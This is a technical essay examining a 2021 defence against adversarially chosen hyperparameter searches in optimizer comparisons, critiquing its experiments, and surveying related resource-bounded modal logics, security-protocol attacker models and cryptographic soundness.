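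An honest researcher has to pass the same test as the adversary. Suppose p is true and each group of trials supports it 95% of the time. All of the theorem's 53 groups will support p only about 6.6% of the time, and all 14 groups of the sharper condition will do so about 49% of the time. In the remaining cases, B_* reaches no conclusion even though nearly every group supports p.

The researcher may erase a silent log and try again, since the guarantee already allows for adversaries who do so. But with 53 groups per log, trying until one succeeds takes about 800 groups on average, which is most of the adversary's budget of 1,000. With 14 groups per log, it takes about 29. For a 90% chance of success with the first log, each group would have to support p about 99.8% of the time with 53 groups, and about 99.3% with 14.

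The test is this strict because it has to work for the claims on which the adversary has the most influence. For γK = 1, these are claims where one allowed distribution leads to p 73% of the time and another leads to ¬p 73% of the time. A claim with 95% support is much harder to reverse. Each group then has at most a 13.6% chance of concluding ¬p under any allowed distribution, by step 4 of the proof with p and ¬p exchanged. Three groups would be enough to make it very unlikely that all of them conclude ¬p, and they would all agree on p about 86% of the time. But the researcher doesn't know the level of support before running the search, so they can't just choose R = 3.

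Larger groups are another way to get more agreement, because a search with more trials is more likely to find good hyperparameters for each optimizer. They also give the adversary more influence. Take γ = 0.1 and a budget of 10,000 trials. The sharper condition gives:

| Trials per group | γK | Groups | Trials in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 14 | 140 |
| 20 | 2 | 24 | 480 |
| 50 | 5 | 102 | 5,100 |

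With 50 trials per group, the researcher needs more than half of the adversary's budget for one log, and all 102 groups must agree. The coin-toss bound would reduce these numbers, but large groups would still conflict with a small γK. Cooper and colleagues relaxed the unanimity requirement when they ran the defence.

### Search settings the theorem does not cover

γ can be finite only if all allowed distributions have the same support, so any event possible under one must be possible under all. If ν gives an event probability zero and μ does not, no finite multiple of ν's probability reaches μ's, so D_∞(μ‖ν) is infinite.

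The theorem does not cover the reversals that motivated the work. In the VGG16 comparison, one search fixed Adam's ε at its default of 10⁻⁸ and the other included values up to 10¹². Treated as a distribution, the first search gives large values of ε zero probability. The MNIST grids have the same problem because they were spaced differently, so each contained learning rates that the other could never try. Random search over each grid's points would give an infinite γ, and the theorem would give no guarantee for any R.

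Even narrowing the range of a search changes it more than the theorem allows. Suppose one search draws learning rates from a wide range and another draws from the lower half of that range, with the same relative probabilities. If the lower half has probability ½ in the wide search, then the divergence of the narrow search from the wide one is ln 2, or about 0.69, by a formula of van Erven and Harremoës. But the divergence of the wide search from the narrow one is infinite, because the narrow search never draws from the upper half.

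Ordinary choices of distribution over the same range can also make the theorem trivial. Many people draw learning rates uniformly. Many others draw them log-uniformly, which makes a value between 0.01 and 0.1 as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. On the interval from 0.01 to 1, the log-uniform distribution is about 21.5 times as dense as the uniform one at the lower end, so γ is about 3.07. With only three trials per group, γK is then 9.2, and the theorem is trivial for a budget of 1,000 groups.

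With ten trials per group, getting γK down to 1 requires that the allowed distributions differ by at most about 10% in the probability of any event. In practice, researchers first agree on a range and a distribution, and can then make small adjustments.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and reply that any defence depends on the search settings it uses and that which choices are reasonable depends on what the machine-learning community accepts. They therefore ask researchers to state how they chose their settings. In the dissertation, Cooper adds that the guarantee carries over to other tasks if there is an upper limit on how much the search settings can control the hyperparameters, but does not recommend this particular defence for every task.

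The reply is fair, since no procedure can account for hyperparameters it isn't allowed to try. But it doesn't resolve the original dispute, which was about whether a search should include large values of ε. The theorem applies only after the 2017 team and its critics have settled that question.

As a rule of thumb, Cooper also suggests choosing a range wide enough to include values at which the optimizers' performance starts to fall. If the hyperparameters act separately, this would catch a range that stops too early. It would probably not have caught the problem with Adam, where a large ε helps only if the learning rate rises too. A researcher who widened one range at a time would see performance fall at each edge and stop there.

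The conclusion can be false even when everyone agrees on the settings. If everyone agrees to leave ε at its default and to draw learning rates from one distribution over the 2017 range, γ is zero, and eight groups are enough to defend against an adversary with a budget of 1,000 groups. If the groups are large enough to find a good learning rate for each optimizer, Adam will probably be less accurate than the non-adaptive optimizers in all eight. The theorem then guarantees that no adversary within the budget can make B_* reverse its false conclusion that the non-adaptive optimizers are more accurate.

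## The experiments with the defence

Cooper and colleagues tested the defence twice in 2021, once for each version of their paper. Both times they used a looser procedure than the one in the theorem, because drawing many subsamples from one set of runs is easier than doing many separate groups of runs.

### Logistic regression on MNIST

In the February version, Cooper and colleagues returned to logistic regression on MNIST, where two grids of learning rates had produced opposite winners, and this time compared Nesterov, heavy ball and Adam. They ran a random search with 125 trials and drew 10,000 random subsamples of 11 trials each. In each subsample, the naive reasoner picked the optimizer with the best result. The defended reasoner accepted an optimizer as the winner only if it won in at least 90% of the subsamples.

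| Comparison | First optimizer ahead | Second optimizer ahead | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov and heavy ball | 47.52% | 52.48% | nothing |
| Adam and heavy ball | 0.83% | 99.17% | heavy ball is better |
| Nesterov and Adam | 94.91% | 5.09% | Nesterov is better |

The defended reasoner rightly withheld judgement on Nesterov and heavy ball, the pair whose order had depended on the grid. It still reached a conclusion about Adam in both of the other comparisons.

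The 10,000 subsamples overlap heavily, so they contain much less evidence than 10,000 independent ones would. Only 11 separate groups of 11 fit into 125 trials, and each trial appears in 8.8% of the subsamples. If a single Adam run had beaten every heavy-ball run, Adam would have won at least 8.8% of the subsamples, but heavy ball could still have won up to 91.2% and passed the test. Two such runs would have given Adam about 17% and blocked the conclusion. Under Definition 7, one such run is enough to block it, because its group breaks the unanimity. Ignoring a single outlier is reasonable if it was luck, but a narrow region of good settings, like the one that rescued Adam on VGG16, can also look like a single outlier if the search hits it only once.

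### VGG16 on CIFAR-10

For the final version, Cooper and colleagues went back to VGG16 and collected 200 logs each for SGD, heavy ball and Adam. Each of these logs holds one training run with randomly drawn hyperparameters. Runs with the same number form a pair, so there are 200 pairs for each comparison with Adam. Their procedure, Algorithm 1, works as follows:

1. Draw 11 of the 200 pairs at random.
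2. For each pair, note whether the non-adaptive optimizer was more accurate than Adam (p) or not (¬p).
3. Take the majority of the 11 verdicts as the conclusion of the subsample.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Accept a conclusion if the share of subsamples that reached it is at least as high as a chosen threshold. Otherwise conclude nothing.

They reported the outcome for three thresholds.

| Comparison | Share for p | Share for ¬p | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
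|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD and Adam | 0.213 | 0.788 | ¬p | nothing | nothing |
| Heavy ball and Adam | 0.168 | 0.832 | ¬p | ¬p | nothing |

Rejecting p for heavy ball is enough to contradict the 2017 conclusion. The defended reasoner draws no conclusion about either comparison at a threshold of 0.9, the value used for MNIST.

The majority vote in step 3 makes a modest lead look larger. With 11 votes, a share of 0.788 means Adam did at least as well as SGD in about 61% of the pairs, and 0.832 corresponds to about 63%. To pass the thresholds of 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9, an optimizer needs roughly 60%, 62% and 68% of the pairs. The size of the subsample matters as much as the threshold, and the procedure doesn't determine which size is right. If Cooper and colleagues had drawn 51 pairs instead of 11, the same 61% would have produced a share of about 97%, and the reasoner would have concluded ¬p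 at every threshold.

The accuracies printed in the appendix suggest an even smaller lead. Adam does at least as well as heavy ball in 120 of the 200 pairs, and at least as well as SGD in about 115. Majority votes over 11 of these pairs would give shares of about 0.76 and 0.70, so the reasoner would reject p only for heavy ball, and only at the lowest threshold. It is unclear why these shares differ from the published ones, though Cooper and colleagues may have matched the runs differently.

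### Where Algorithm 1 departs from Definition 7

The implemented defence differs enough from the theoretical one that Theorem 1 does not cover it, though the appendix calls the implementation "a bit different".

| | Definition 7 | Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | one log with K·R trials | a set of logs with one run each |
| Groups | R groups with no trial in common | 10,000 overlapping subsamples |
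| Verdict of a group | the naive reasoner judges the K trials together | the majority of 11 separate verdicts |
| Agreement required | all groups | a fixed share of the subsamples |

The proof of the theorem needs independent groups that all agree, so it does not carry over.

The change of input is the most dangerous one. If each run is a separate log, the adversary can erase individual runs. Heavy ball beat Adam outright in 80 of the 200 printed pairs, or 40%. For heavy ball to win at the 0.9 threshold, it must win about 136 of 200 pairs. An adversary who wants that result can run pairs until heavy ball has 136 wins, which takes about 340 pairs on average, and then erase all but 64 of the others. Reaching the opposite conclusion this way takes even less compute. An adversary with less than twice the honest researcher's compute can therefore produce either conclusion.

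Keeping the single-log rule of Definition 7 would remove this easy attack, though it would not restore the proof.

### Why majority votes can contradict each other

A second problem with majority votes appears as soon as there is more than one claim. Take three logs and two claims, p and q:

| | p | q | p ∧ q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First log | yes | yes | yes |
| Second log | yes | no | no |
| Third log | no | yes | no |
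| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each log is consistent, but the majority verdicts are to accept p, accept q, and reject "p and q". A reasoner who adopts all three verdicts breaks the rules for a consistent Type 1 reasoner. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

Rankings can go wrong in a similar way, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out for elections in the eighteenth century. Suppose the order from best to worst is SGD, heavy ball, Adam in one log; heavy ball, Adam, SGD in another; and Adam, SGD, heavy ball in a third. The majority ranking is then circular, because SGD beats heavy ball, heavy ball beats Adam, and Adam beats SGD, each in two of the three logs.

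The thresholds in Algorithm 1 don't prevent this. If each of the three rankings made up a third of the 200 logs, each step of the circle would have the support of 67% of the logs but would win the majority vote in about 88% of the subsamples, so the reasoner would accept the whole circle at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.75 applied directly to the logs would be safe, because no log can support more than two of the three steps, so the average support per step cannot exceed 67%. Definition 7 avoids the problem altogether because it accepts only claims that all the groups share.

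Neither problem can arise when the reasoner tests a single claim. Each log supports either p or ¬p, so with 11 votes one of them must have a majority. Their shares of the vote add up to 1, so at most one can pass a threshold above one half. Cooper and colleagues test SGD and heavy ball separately, and each row of their results is consistent.

The two rows are less reliable when read together. At the 0.75 threshold, the two published conclusions are that SGD does not beat Adam and that heavy ball does not beat Adam. But Adam does at least as well as both in only about a third of the 200 printed sets of three runs. If the same vote is held on the claim "SGD or heavy ball beats Adam", the claim wins in about 87% of the subsamples. Algorithm 1 would therefore accept it at 0.75 along with the two published conclusions, which together contradict it.

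### How the search ranges were chosen

The procedure can only compare the optimizers over the ranges it draws from, and Cooper and colleagues chose these ranges differently for different optimizers. For Adam, they first searched over ε, training once at every power of ten from 10⁻¹² to 10¹². They then gradually narrowed the range towards the values that did best, ending with 10¹⁰ to 10¹². Like Choi and colleagues, they then drew the ratio of the learning rate to ε, in this case from 0.5 to 0.7. The appendix describes no such narrowing for heavy ball. In the heavy ball logs, learning rates run from about 0 to 1 and momentum constants from about 0.5 to 1.

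By the formula in the background section, Adam with a huge ε takes the same steps as heavy ball with a learning rate of (1 − β₁) times that ratio. Adam's logs don't give β₁. If it stayed at its usual 0.9, every Adam run was practically a heavy-ball run with momentum 0.9 and a learning rate between 0.05 and 0.07, so the 200 runs were close to 200 repeats of a single good setting. Their accuracies all lie between 91.01% and 92.14%.

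Heavy ball's runs varied far more. In 65 of the 200, the accuracy was exactly 10.00%, the same as guessing among ten classes. All 65 had learning rates above 0.3, and many also had high momentum. Four heavy-ball runs happened to fall near the region that Adam was imitating, with learning rates from 0.04 to 0.09 and momentum from 0.89 to 0.94. Their accuracies were between 91.73% and 92.06%, similar to Adam's.

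Cooper and colleagues considered the failed runs a point in favour of the defence, because it doesn't base its conclusion on one unlucky result. They also say that this range contains heavy ball's best results, at around 92%. But an ordinary random search keeps only the best trial, so a failed run does no harm unless every other trial fails too. In Algorithm 1, each failed run counts as a vote for Adam. Without the 65 pairs in which heavy ball failed, heavy ball wins 80 of the remaining 135, Adam wins 53, and two are ties. Deleting failures after the fact would be cherry-picking, but a preliminary search for heavy ball like the one for Adam would have excluded most of them beforehand.

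The naive reasoner from the MNIST test, which compared the best trial of each optimizer in a subsample, gives the opposite answer on the same runs. On subsamples of 11 from the printed VGG16 runs, it would favour heavy ball over Adam about 85% of the time and SGD over Adam about 70% of the time. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.8, the defended reasoner would then conclude that heavy ball is better than Adam, whereas the published test concluded at both thresholds that it is not.

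| | Best of 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Heavy ball | 92.44% |
| SGD | 92.33% |
| Adam | 92.14% |

These gaps are small compared with the spread of Adam's own runs, so they are not good evidence that heavy ball is better. The two rules give different results because a majority over pairs measures which optimizer does better in a typical run from its range, while comparing the best trials measures which does better after tuning. The first rule favours a narrow range around a good setting. Under the second, a wide range does little harm as long as it includes good settings. Wilson and colleagues had compared tuned optimizers in 2017, so the second rule is closer to the comparison in dispute.

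If both optimizers had gone through the same preliminary search, Algorithm 1 would probably have concluded nothing. In the region where Adam imitates heavy ball, each would win about half the pairs. The claim that heavy ball is better would be false, because the two are equally good, but the share for ¬p would stay near one half, below the required 0.75. Votes between pairs can't establish a tie, so a researcher would have to estimate the difference in accuracy and show that it is too small to matter.

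The experiment therefore adds little to the earlier five-seed rerun, which had already shown that Adam can match the other two. The preliminary search over ε also settled the original dispute before the defence began. Cooper writes in the dissertation that researchers may accept the search with the default ε, the search with large values, or neither, but not both. The team had accepted the search with large values when it chose a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹².

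### Later work on abstaining

Another chapter of Cooper's dissertation applies a related idea to predictions about people. One of its datasets is COMPAS, which researchers use to predict whether someone who has been arrested will commit another crime. Cooper trained 100 random forests (models that combine many decision trees), each on a different random resample of the training data. All 100 models made the same prediction for one person in the test set, but for another, 50 predicted a new crime and 50 did not, so the prediction that person would get from a single model depended on chance.

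Cooper uses a score called self-consistency, which is roughly the probability that two of the models agree about a person. It runs from about 0.5 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. About 20% of the predictions for COMPAS scored 0.5. To deal with this disagreement, the chapter uses ensembles, groups of models that vote on each case and abstain when they disagree too much.

Like the defended reasoner, such an ensemble abstains when a different run could easily have given the opposite answer. It votes on one yes-or-no question per person, so the contradictions between majority votes do not arise within a single case. But the models share the same search settings and differ only in their resampled data and random seeds, and the method has no adversary or compute budget. The ensemble can detect a prediction that depends on luck, but if all 100 models share poor hyperparameters, they may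 agree on a wrong prediction, and the ensemble will not abstain.

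## Other logics of agents and adversaries with limited resources

Logicians developed modal logics for agents with limits long before the 2021 paper. Some of these logics limit how far an agent controls the outcome, while others limit the resources a group may use, what an eavesdropper can work out from intercepted messages, or how fast an attacker's computing time may grow.

### Ability without a budget

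The closest relatives of ◇_t are logics of the word "can". Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, argued that abilities do not follow the same formal rules as ordinary possibility. Someone drawing a card from a shuffled deck can ensure that it is red or black, but can ensure neither that it is red nor that it is black. So "can", unlike the ordinary ◇, does not distribute over "or". Success does not prove ability either, since a poor darts player may hit the bullseye once by luck.

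Mark Brown's *On the Logic of Ability* (1988) gives a definition that fits both observations. Instead of single worlds, an agent has access to clusters of worlds. Each cluster stands for something the agent could do, and the worlds in it are the ways this could turn out. Then:

"can φ" is true at a world if some accessible cluster contains only worlds where φ is true

Drawing a card gives one cluster that contains both red worlds and black worlds. "Red or black" is true in every world in the cluster, so the agent can bring it about. Neither "red" nor "black" is true in all of them, so the agent can't bring about either one, even if the card drawn is red.

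An adversary, like the darts player, can succeed by luck. The formula p → ◇_t p is valid, but a search that happened to lead the reasoner to p does not show that ◇_t B p was true before the search began.

Kenny also doubted the step from "I can touch my toes" to "I can touch my toes or hit the bullseye". ◇_t allows this step because it is monotonic. The step sounds wrong in English because "can do this or that" usually means that you can do either one, whereas ◇_t (p ∨ q) means only that the adversary can ensure that at least one of p and q is true.

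Marc Pauly's coalition logic applies the same idea to groups of agents who act at the same time. For a group C, called a coalition, the definition is:

⟨C⟩φ is true at a state if the members of C have a joint action that leads to a state where φ is true, whatever the other agents do

*A Logic of Inability* (2026), which builds on Pauly's system, describes this as one-step enforceability, as opposed to achievement over time.

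Suppose one researcher chooses the grid for a comparison and another chooses the batch size, and neither knows the other's choice.

| | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Fine grid | SGD wins | Adam wins |
| Coarse grid | Adam wins | SGD wins |

Neither researcher alone can ensure that SGD wins, and neither alone can ensure that Adam wins, though each can trivially ensure that one or the other wins. Together they can ensure either result.

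Two separate groups can never ensure contradictory results. If one could ensure φ and the other ¬φ, both could act at once, and the outcome would have to satisfy both formulas. A single group, however, may have both abilities, as the two researchers do when they cooperate. The axiom of t-non-deception rules this out for B p and B ¬p. It is therefore an additional requirement on the reasoner, one that does not follow from any logic of ability.

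◇_t has the same two layers as Brown's and Pauly's operators: the adversary chooses a strategy, and chance takes the place of the other agents. This is why axiom K and the law for "or" fail for the two evenly matched optimizers. ◇_t adds a budget. In Brown's and Pauly's logics, actions use no resources, and an agent lacks only control over the result.

### Coalitions with a budget

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced, extends statements about what a coalition can enforce to plans with many steps. Natasha Alechina, Brian Logan, Hoang Nga Nguyen and Abdur Rakib then added costs, first to coalition logic and afterwards to ATL, as *Model checking coalitional games in shortage resource scenarios* (2013) recounts. In their resource-bounded ATL (RB-ATL), every action has a cost, and a bound b lists how much of each resource the coalition may use.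 The main truth clause is:

⟨⟨A^b⟩⟩(φ U ψ) is true at a state if coalition A has a strategy such that, on every path that could result,

- ψ becomes true at some point, and φ is true at every point before that
- the total cost of A's actions never exceeds b

The letter U stands for "until". To express that A can reach a goal ψ, one lets φ be a tautology.

*Reasoning about Resource-bounded Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, 2011) illustrates the logic with a journey from Nottingham to Amsterdam. The two resources are hours in the air and hours on trains. The traveller has to take a two-hour train to London, and can then either fly to Amsterdam in two hours or go by rail through Paris, which takes two more legs of three hours each. A second agent, representing bad weather and the like, can delay any flight but no train.

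The rail journey takes eight hours, so the traveller can ensure an arrival on time with a bound of ten train hours and no flying hours. The traveller cannot ensure it with five flying hours and three train hours, because the second agent may delay the flight, even though the flight fits easily within this bound. Unlimited flying hours would not help, because every route with at most three train hours includes a flight.

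The limited resources are the coalition's. The second agent's actions do not count toward b, and in this example they cost nothing anyway.

A model-checking program takes a complete description of a finite system and works out where such a formula is true. For RB-ATL, the original procedure takes time of order |φ|^(2r+1) × |G|, where |φ| is the length of the formula, r the number of resources and |G| the size of the system. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2015) gives an exponent of only r, but its proof allows for up to |φ|^(r+1) subformulas, so the older figure looks safer. Either way, the time is polynomial for a fixed number of resources, as long as a bound of 50 counts as 50 symbols.

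The problem becomes much harder if actions can also produce resources, because an agent may then repeat a loop many times to collect enough for a later action. Alechina and colleagues prove that checking is still possible in principle but EXPSPACE-hard, so the memory needed can grow exponentially. With a single resource, polynomial memory is enough. Some closely related logics are undecidable, meaning that no program can check all their formulas. Decidability depends partly on whether agents can always do nothing without using resources.

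The adversary in the 2021 paper falls under the easy case in these divisions because it can always stop without using any resource, has only one resource, and cannot regain computing time. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) gives simpler checking algorithms for systems in which at least one resource can only decrease.

Even so, model checking does not make the defended reasoner B_* practical. The algorithms need a complete map of the states, including the result of each possible action. For B_*, building this map would require the same searches that the researcher lacks the resources to run.

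### Worst-case cost and expected cost

RB-ATL limits the resources used on every path, while ◇_t limits the average. The difference matters for the evenly matched optimizers, where each one-hour search has probability ½ of favouring J and the adversary wants a log in which J wins.

| Requirement | Smallest budget |
|---|---|
| J wins on every path, and no path costs more than the budget | none is large enough |
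| J wins with probability 1, and the average cost is within the budget | 2 hours |
| J wins within the budget with probability at least 90% | 4 hours |
| J wins within the budget with probability at least 99% | 7 hours |

RB-ATL would model chance as an opponent who can make J lose every time, so no bound would be enough. If the searches always gave the same winner, as the MNIST grids probably nearly do, the worst-case and average budgets would be equal.

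A strategy whose resource use never exceeds t also uses at most t on average. A reasoner who is non-deceptive when the adversary's average resource use is limited is therefore also non-deceptive when the adversary's worst-case use is limited. The converse fails, so Cooper and colleagues chose the more demanding requirement.

A logic with almost the same operator as ◇_t already exists. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, work with rPATL, a version of ATL for games that involve chance. One of its formulas is

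⟨⟨C⟩⟩ R_{≤x} [F φ]

The formula is true if coalition C has a strategy that keeps the expected cost of reaching φ at or below x, whatever the other players do. (R stands for "reward", which here is a cost, and F for "eventually".) A path that never reaches φ has infinite cost.

Under this convention, a finite bound x on the expected cost covers two conditions in Definition 5, because it also guarantees that the strategy reaches φ with probability 1. If a strategy had any positive probability of never reaching φ, its expected cost would be infinite. With the adversary as the only player, the rPATL formula expresses ◇_t φ when x is t.

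rPATL can also express the requirements in the last two rows of the table. It has a second operator for the probability of reaching φ within a given number of steps, and here each search is one step. A version of non-deception based on deadlines could therefore use existing notation.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues implemented their methods in a program called PRISM-games. It computes exact values for properties with a fixed number of steps. For formulas with no step limit, like the one above, it approximates the value by repeatedly updating an estimate. It needs the probability of every transition, which a researcher comparing optimizers does not have.

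### Limits on the strategy itself

Under ◇_t, thinking uses no resources, and a suitable strategy only has to exist. Several recent logics limit the strategy itself, either in addition to or instead of the resources it uses.

*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) defines a strategy as a list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". One number, k, limits the total length of the conditions, and another, b, limits the resources the actions can use, which can't be replenished. Goals can be true to a degree between 0 and 1.

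In one example, a carrier and a drone must reach a rescue zone while avoiding a villain, using rules of complexity at most 2 and at most 5 units of energy. Checking formulas that express such goals takes polynomial time when the complexity limit k and the energy limit b are fixed. When both are part of the input, the problem is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time with a solver for NP problems.

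Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, limit the time needed to compute each move. Their agents play a family of ever larger games, and a single program must win all of them within a given bound, such as polynomial time. In one example, a coffee machine counts how many times its users ask for sugar. It then computes the Fibonacci number with that index, and the last user, Bob, gets sugar if the number is odd. At least one of any two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers is odd, so Bob can always get sugar by choosing whether to make the last request. Computing the number by plain recursion takes time exponential in the number of users, but storing intermediate results makes the time linear, so Bob has a polynomial-time strategy for getting sugar.

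Dima and Jamroga prove that polynomial-time agents can do strictly less than exponential-time agents, and that model checking is undecidable even for very restricted inputs. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) checks a probabilistic version of ATL for strategies with limited memory and reports that the problem is undecidable when memory is infinite.

None of these limits covers the difficulty of *discovering* a strategy, which was the main obstacle in the VGG16 comparison. The plan that reversed the result fits on one line and can be carried out without thought, so it would satisfy any reasonable limit on length or computing time.

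### What an eavesdropper can compute

In security, an attacker may have all the data it needs and still be unable to use it. Ordinary logics of knowledge cannot express this, because they assume that agents know every logical consequence of what they know. In such a logic, an attacker that knows the product of two primes also knows the primes.

Halpern and Pucella, in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, avoid this assumption by giving each agent i an algorithm A_i. Its inputs are a formula and the agent's local state, which is the record of messages that the agent has sent and received, along with any keys it started with. Its output is "Yes", "No" or "?", where "?" means that the algorithm lacks the resources to work out an answer. The logic has two operators for knowledge:

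- K_i φ is true if φ is true in every situation that agent i cannot tell apart from the present one by its local state
- X_i φ is true if A_i outputs "Yes" when given φ and agent i's local state

The limited resources are the attacker's, as in the 2021 paper, but the limit is on drawing conclusions instead of on taking actions.

Their main example is a simplified form of the Needham-Schroeder-Lowe protocol, which lets two parties, A and B, confirm each other's identity:

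1. A picks a random number n_A and sends it to B with A's name, encrypted so that only B can read it.
2. B picks a random number n_B and sends back n_A, n_B and B's name, encrypted so that only A can read them.
3. A sends n_B back to B, again encrypted for B.

After the second step, A can be sure the reply came from B, since nobody else could have read n_A. This reasoning works only if n_A stays secret.

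Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts the second message. Let p be the claim that the eavesdropper has received a message with n_A inside it. In this logic a number counts as inside a message even if it is encrypted, so p is true, and K p is true too. By the ordinary standard of knowledge, then, the eavesdropper knows the secret.

Whether X p is true depends on the eavesdropper's algorithm. The standard choice is the Dolev-Yao attacker, which can take messages apart but can decrypt them only with keys it has. Its algorithm first checks whether n_A is among the keys the eavesdropper started with, and then checks the intercepted message. The message is not itself n_A, and opening it requires A's private key, which the eavesdropper does not have. The algorithm outputs "No", so X p is false and n_A remains secret. If the eavesdropper had A's private key, the same algorithm would open the message,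 split it into parts, find n_A and output "Yes".

Modeling a stronger attacker requires changing only the algorithm, not the logic. Suppose a server sends a user a random number, and the user returns it encrypted with a password. An eavesdropper who sees both messages can guess a password, encrypt the number with it and compare the result with what the user sent, without contacting the server again. A Dolev-Yao attacker does not make such guesses, so Halpern and Pucella add an algorithm, based on work by Gavin Lowe, that does. Screening random seeds on a laptop before running any search is similar to testing guesses offline, and the 2021 model rules it out by assumption.

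X_i is defined in the same way as B, with messages in place of logs and the algorithm A_i in place of the function F. But F belongs to the reasoner who needs protection, while the A_i of interest here is the attacker's.

Halpern and Pucella also don't require X_i to be closed under modus ponens, so their logic would allow the defended reasoner with the four optimizers, which accepted p and p → q but not q. A researcher who cannot work out whether ◇_t B_n ¬p is true could output "?". Their logic also allows wrong answers. They call an algorithm sound if all its "Yes" and "No" answers are correct. Like t-soundness, this is a separate requirement that someone has to prove.

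### Polynomial-time attackers and the logic S4

Cryptographers usually require that an attacker's running time grow no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter η, such as the length of a protocol's keys. An event is negligible if its probability eventually falls below 1/η^c for every constant c. Cryptographers ignore negligible events in their proofs.

Gergei Bana and Mitsuhiro Okada put this into modal logic in *Semantics for "Enough-Certainty" and Fitting's Embedding of Classical Logic in S4* (2016). S4 is the system with axioms K, T and 4. In their main application, a world is a set of outcomes of the honest parties' and the attacker's coin tosses, and the set must have non-negligible probability. The worlds accessible from it are its non-negligible subsets. A simple claim, such as that two messages are equal, is true at a world if it holds throughout the set except in a negligible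 part.

Every set is a subset of itself, and a subset of a subset is again a subset, so axioms T and 4 hold. Axiom 5 fails because, if the attacker tosses a fair coin, the set of outcomes with heads and the set with tails are both accessible from the set of all outcomes, but neither is accessible from the other.

For example, an attacker might try to guess a random number with η binary digits. The guess is correct with probability 2^(−η), which is negligible, so the outcomes with a correct guess do not form a world. If p is the claim that the guess is correct, □¬p is true. If the secret is a four-digit PIN instead, the probability is 1 in 10,000 however large η is, so the outcomes with a correct guess form a world and ◇p is true.

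"Or" also causes difficulties here. Suppose the attacker tosses a coin and sends "yes" on heads and "no" on tails. At the world consisting of all outcomes, "the attacker sent yes" and "the attacker sent no" are both false, because each fails half the time. Their disjunction is therefore false there too, although the attacker certainly sent one of the two.

Bana and Okada solve this with a translation by the logician Melvin Fitting, which places □◇ in front of statements. The disjunction becomes □◇(p ∨ q), meaning that every non-negligible set of outcomes has a non-negligible subset on which p is true or q is true. The translated formula is true in the example because heads and tails divide any such set into two parts, at least one of which must be non-negligible.

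After this translation, all the rules of classical logic are valid again. A proof about a protocol can therefore start from axioms that hold for every polynomial-time attacker, such as one stating that nobody can compute a fresh random number from messages unrelated to it. It then proceeds by ordinary logical steps, without mentioning probabilities or running times, and its conclusion holds against all such attackers. (Computationally sound proofs are something else, because there the limit falls on the prover.)

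As with ◇_t, the limited resources are the adversary's, but here the adversary's strategy is already fixed and ◇ ranges over the possible random outcomes. ◇ therefore obeys K and distributes over "or" like any ordinary diamond. For example, if a bank card locks after three wrong PINs, a thief has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN, which is enough to make ◇p true. But no strategy is certain to succeed, however much compute it uses, so ◇_t p is false for every t. Hyperparameter searches have no such lock, so the adversary can keep trying until it succeeds.

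The S4 approach would be hard to apply to machine-learning experiments. Its guarantee is about what happens as η grows, and a comparison of two optimizers on CIFAR-10 has no such parameter. A polynomial limit also does not determine whether an attack on a given system takes an hour or a century, which a budget of t hours is meant to address.

### Limits on the reasoner's own proofs

Provability logic reads □p as "p has a proof" in some formal system, and its bounded version reads □_k p as "p has a proof of length at most k". The limit is on the reasoner's own search for proofs, and there need not be an adversary. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a bounded version of Löb's theorem. By the original theorem, a system that can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true" can also prove p. The bounded version applies to programs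 that read each other's source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A program called DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent will cooperate with it. For large enough k, two copies of DupocBot both find the proof and cooperate, although they might seem to be stuck waiting for each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a concrete proof system for such programs, formalizes the theory in the proof checker Lean, and settles the open question of how DupocBot fares against CupodBot, a counterpart that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. If the proof system is sound, anything a program proves is true, but a failed search shows only that no proof of length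 at most k exists. Increasing k lets a program prove more, unlike increasing t, which leaves a defended reasoner with fewer conclusions.

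## Cryptographic proofs that are sound only against limited provers

Cryptographers have been building verifiers with a property close to t-soundness since the 1980s. An adversary with limited compute has almost no chance of getting such a verifier to accept a false statement. The adversary is a prover, who claims to know the result of a computation and sends evidence for it. The verifier's task is to check the claim without repeating the computation.

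### Proofs and arguments

Suppose the prover sends a matrix C and claims that it is the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B, with all arithmetic modulo a prime p. Multiplying A and B by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) describes a quicker check, due to Rūsiņš Freivalds. The verifier picks a random vector x and tests whether Cx equals A(Bx), which takes three million multiplications.

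The test always passes when C is correct. If C is wrong, C − AB has a nonzero row, and that row's product with a random x is zero with probability 1/p. The verifier therefore accepts a wrong C with probability at most 1/p, however the prover chose C.

An interactive proof extends this idea to conversations. Prover and verifier both have the input x, and the prover claims that f(x) = y. They exchange messages, some of which depend on the verifier's random choices, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects. The proof has soundness error δ if, for every x and every strategy P′ of the prover:

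if y ≠ f(x), then Pr[the verifier accepts after talking to P′] ≤ δ

Thaler's definition allows an error of up to 1/3, but the exact figure hardly matters because repetition lowers it. If the verifier runs the protocol k times with new random choices and accepts only if every run passes, an error of δ falls to δ^k. With an error of ½ per run, forty runs lower it to 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion.

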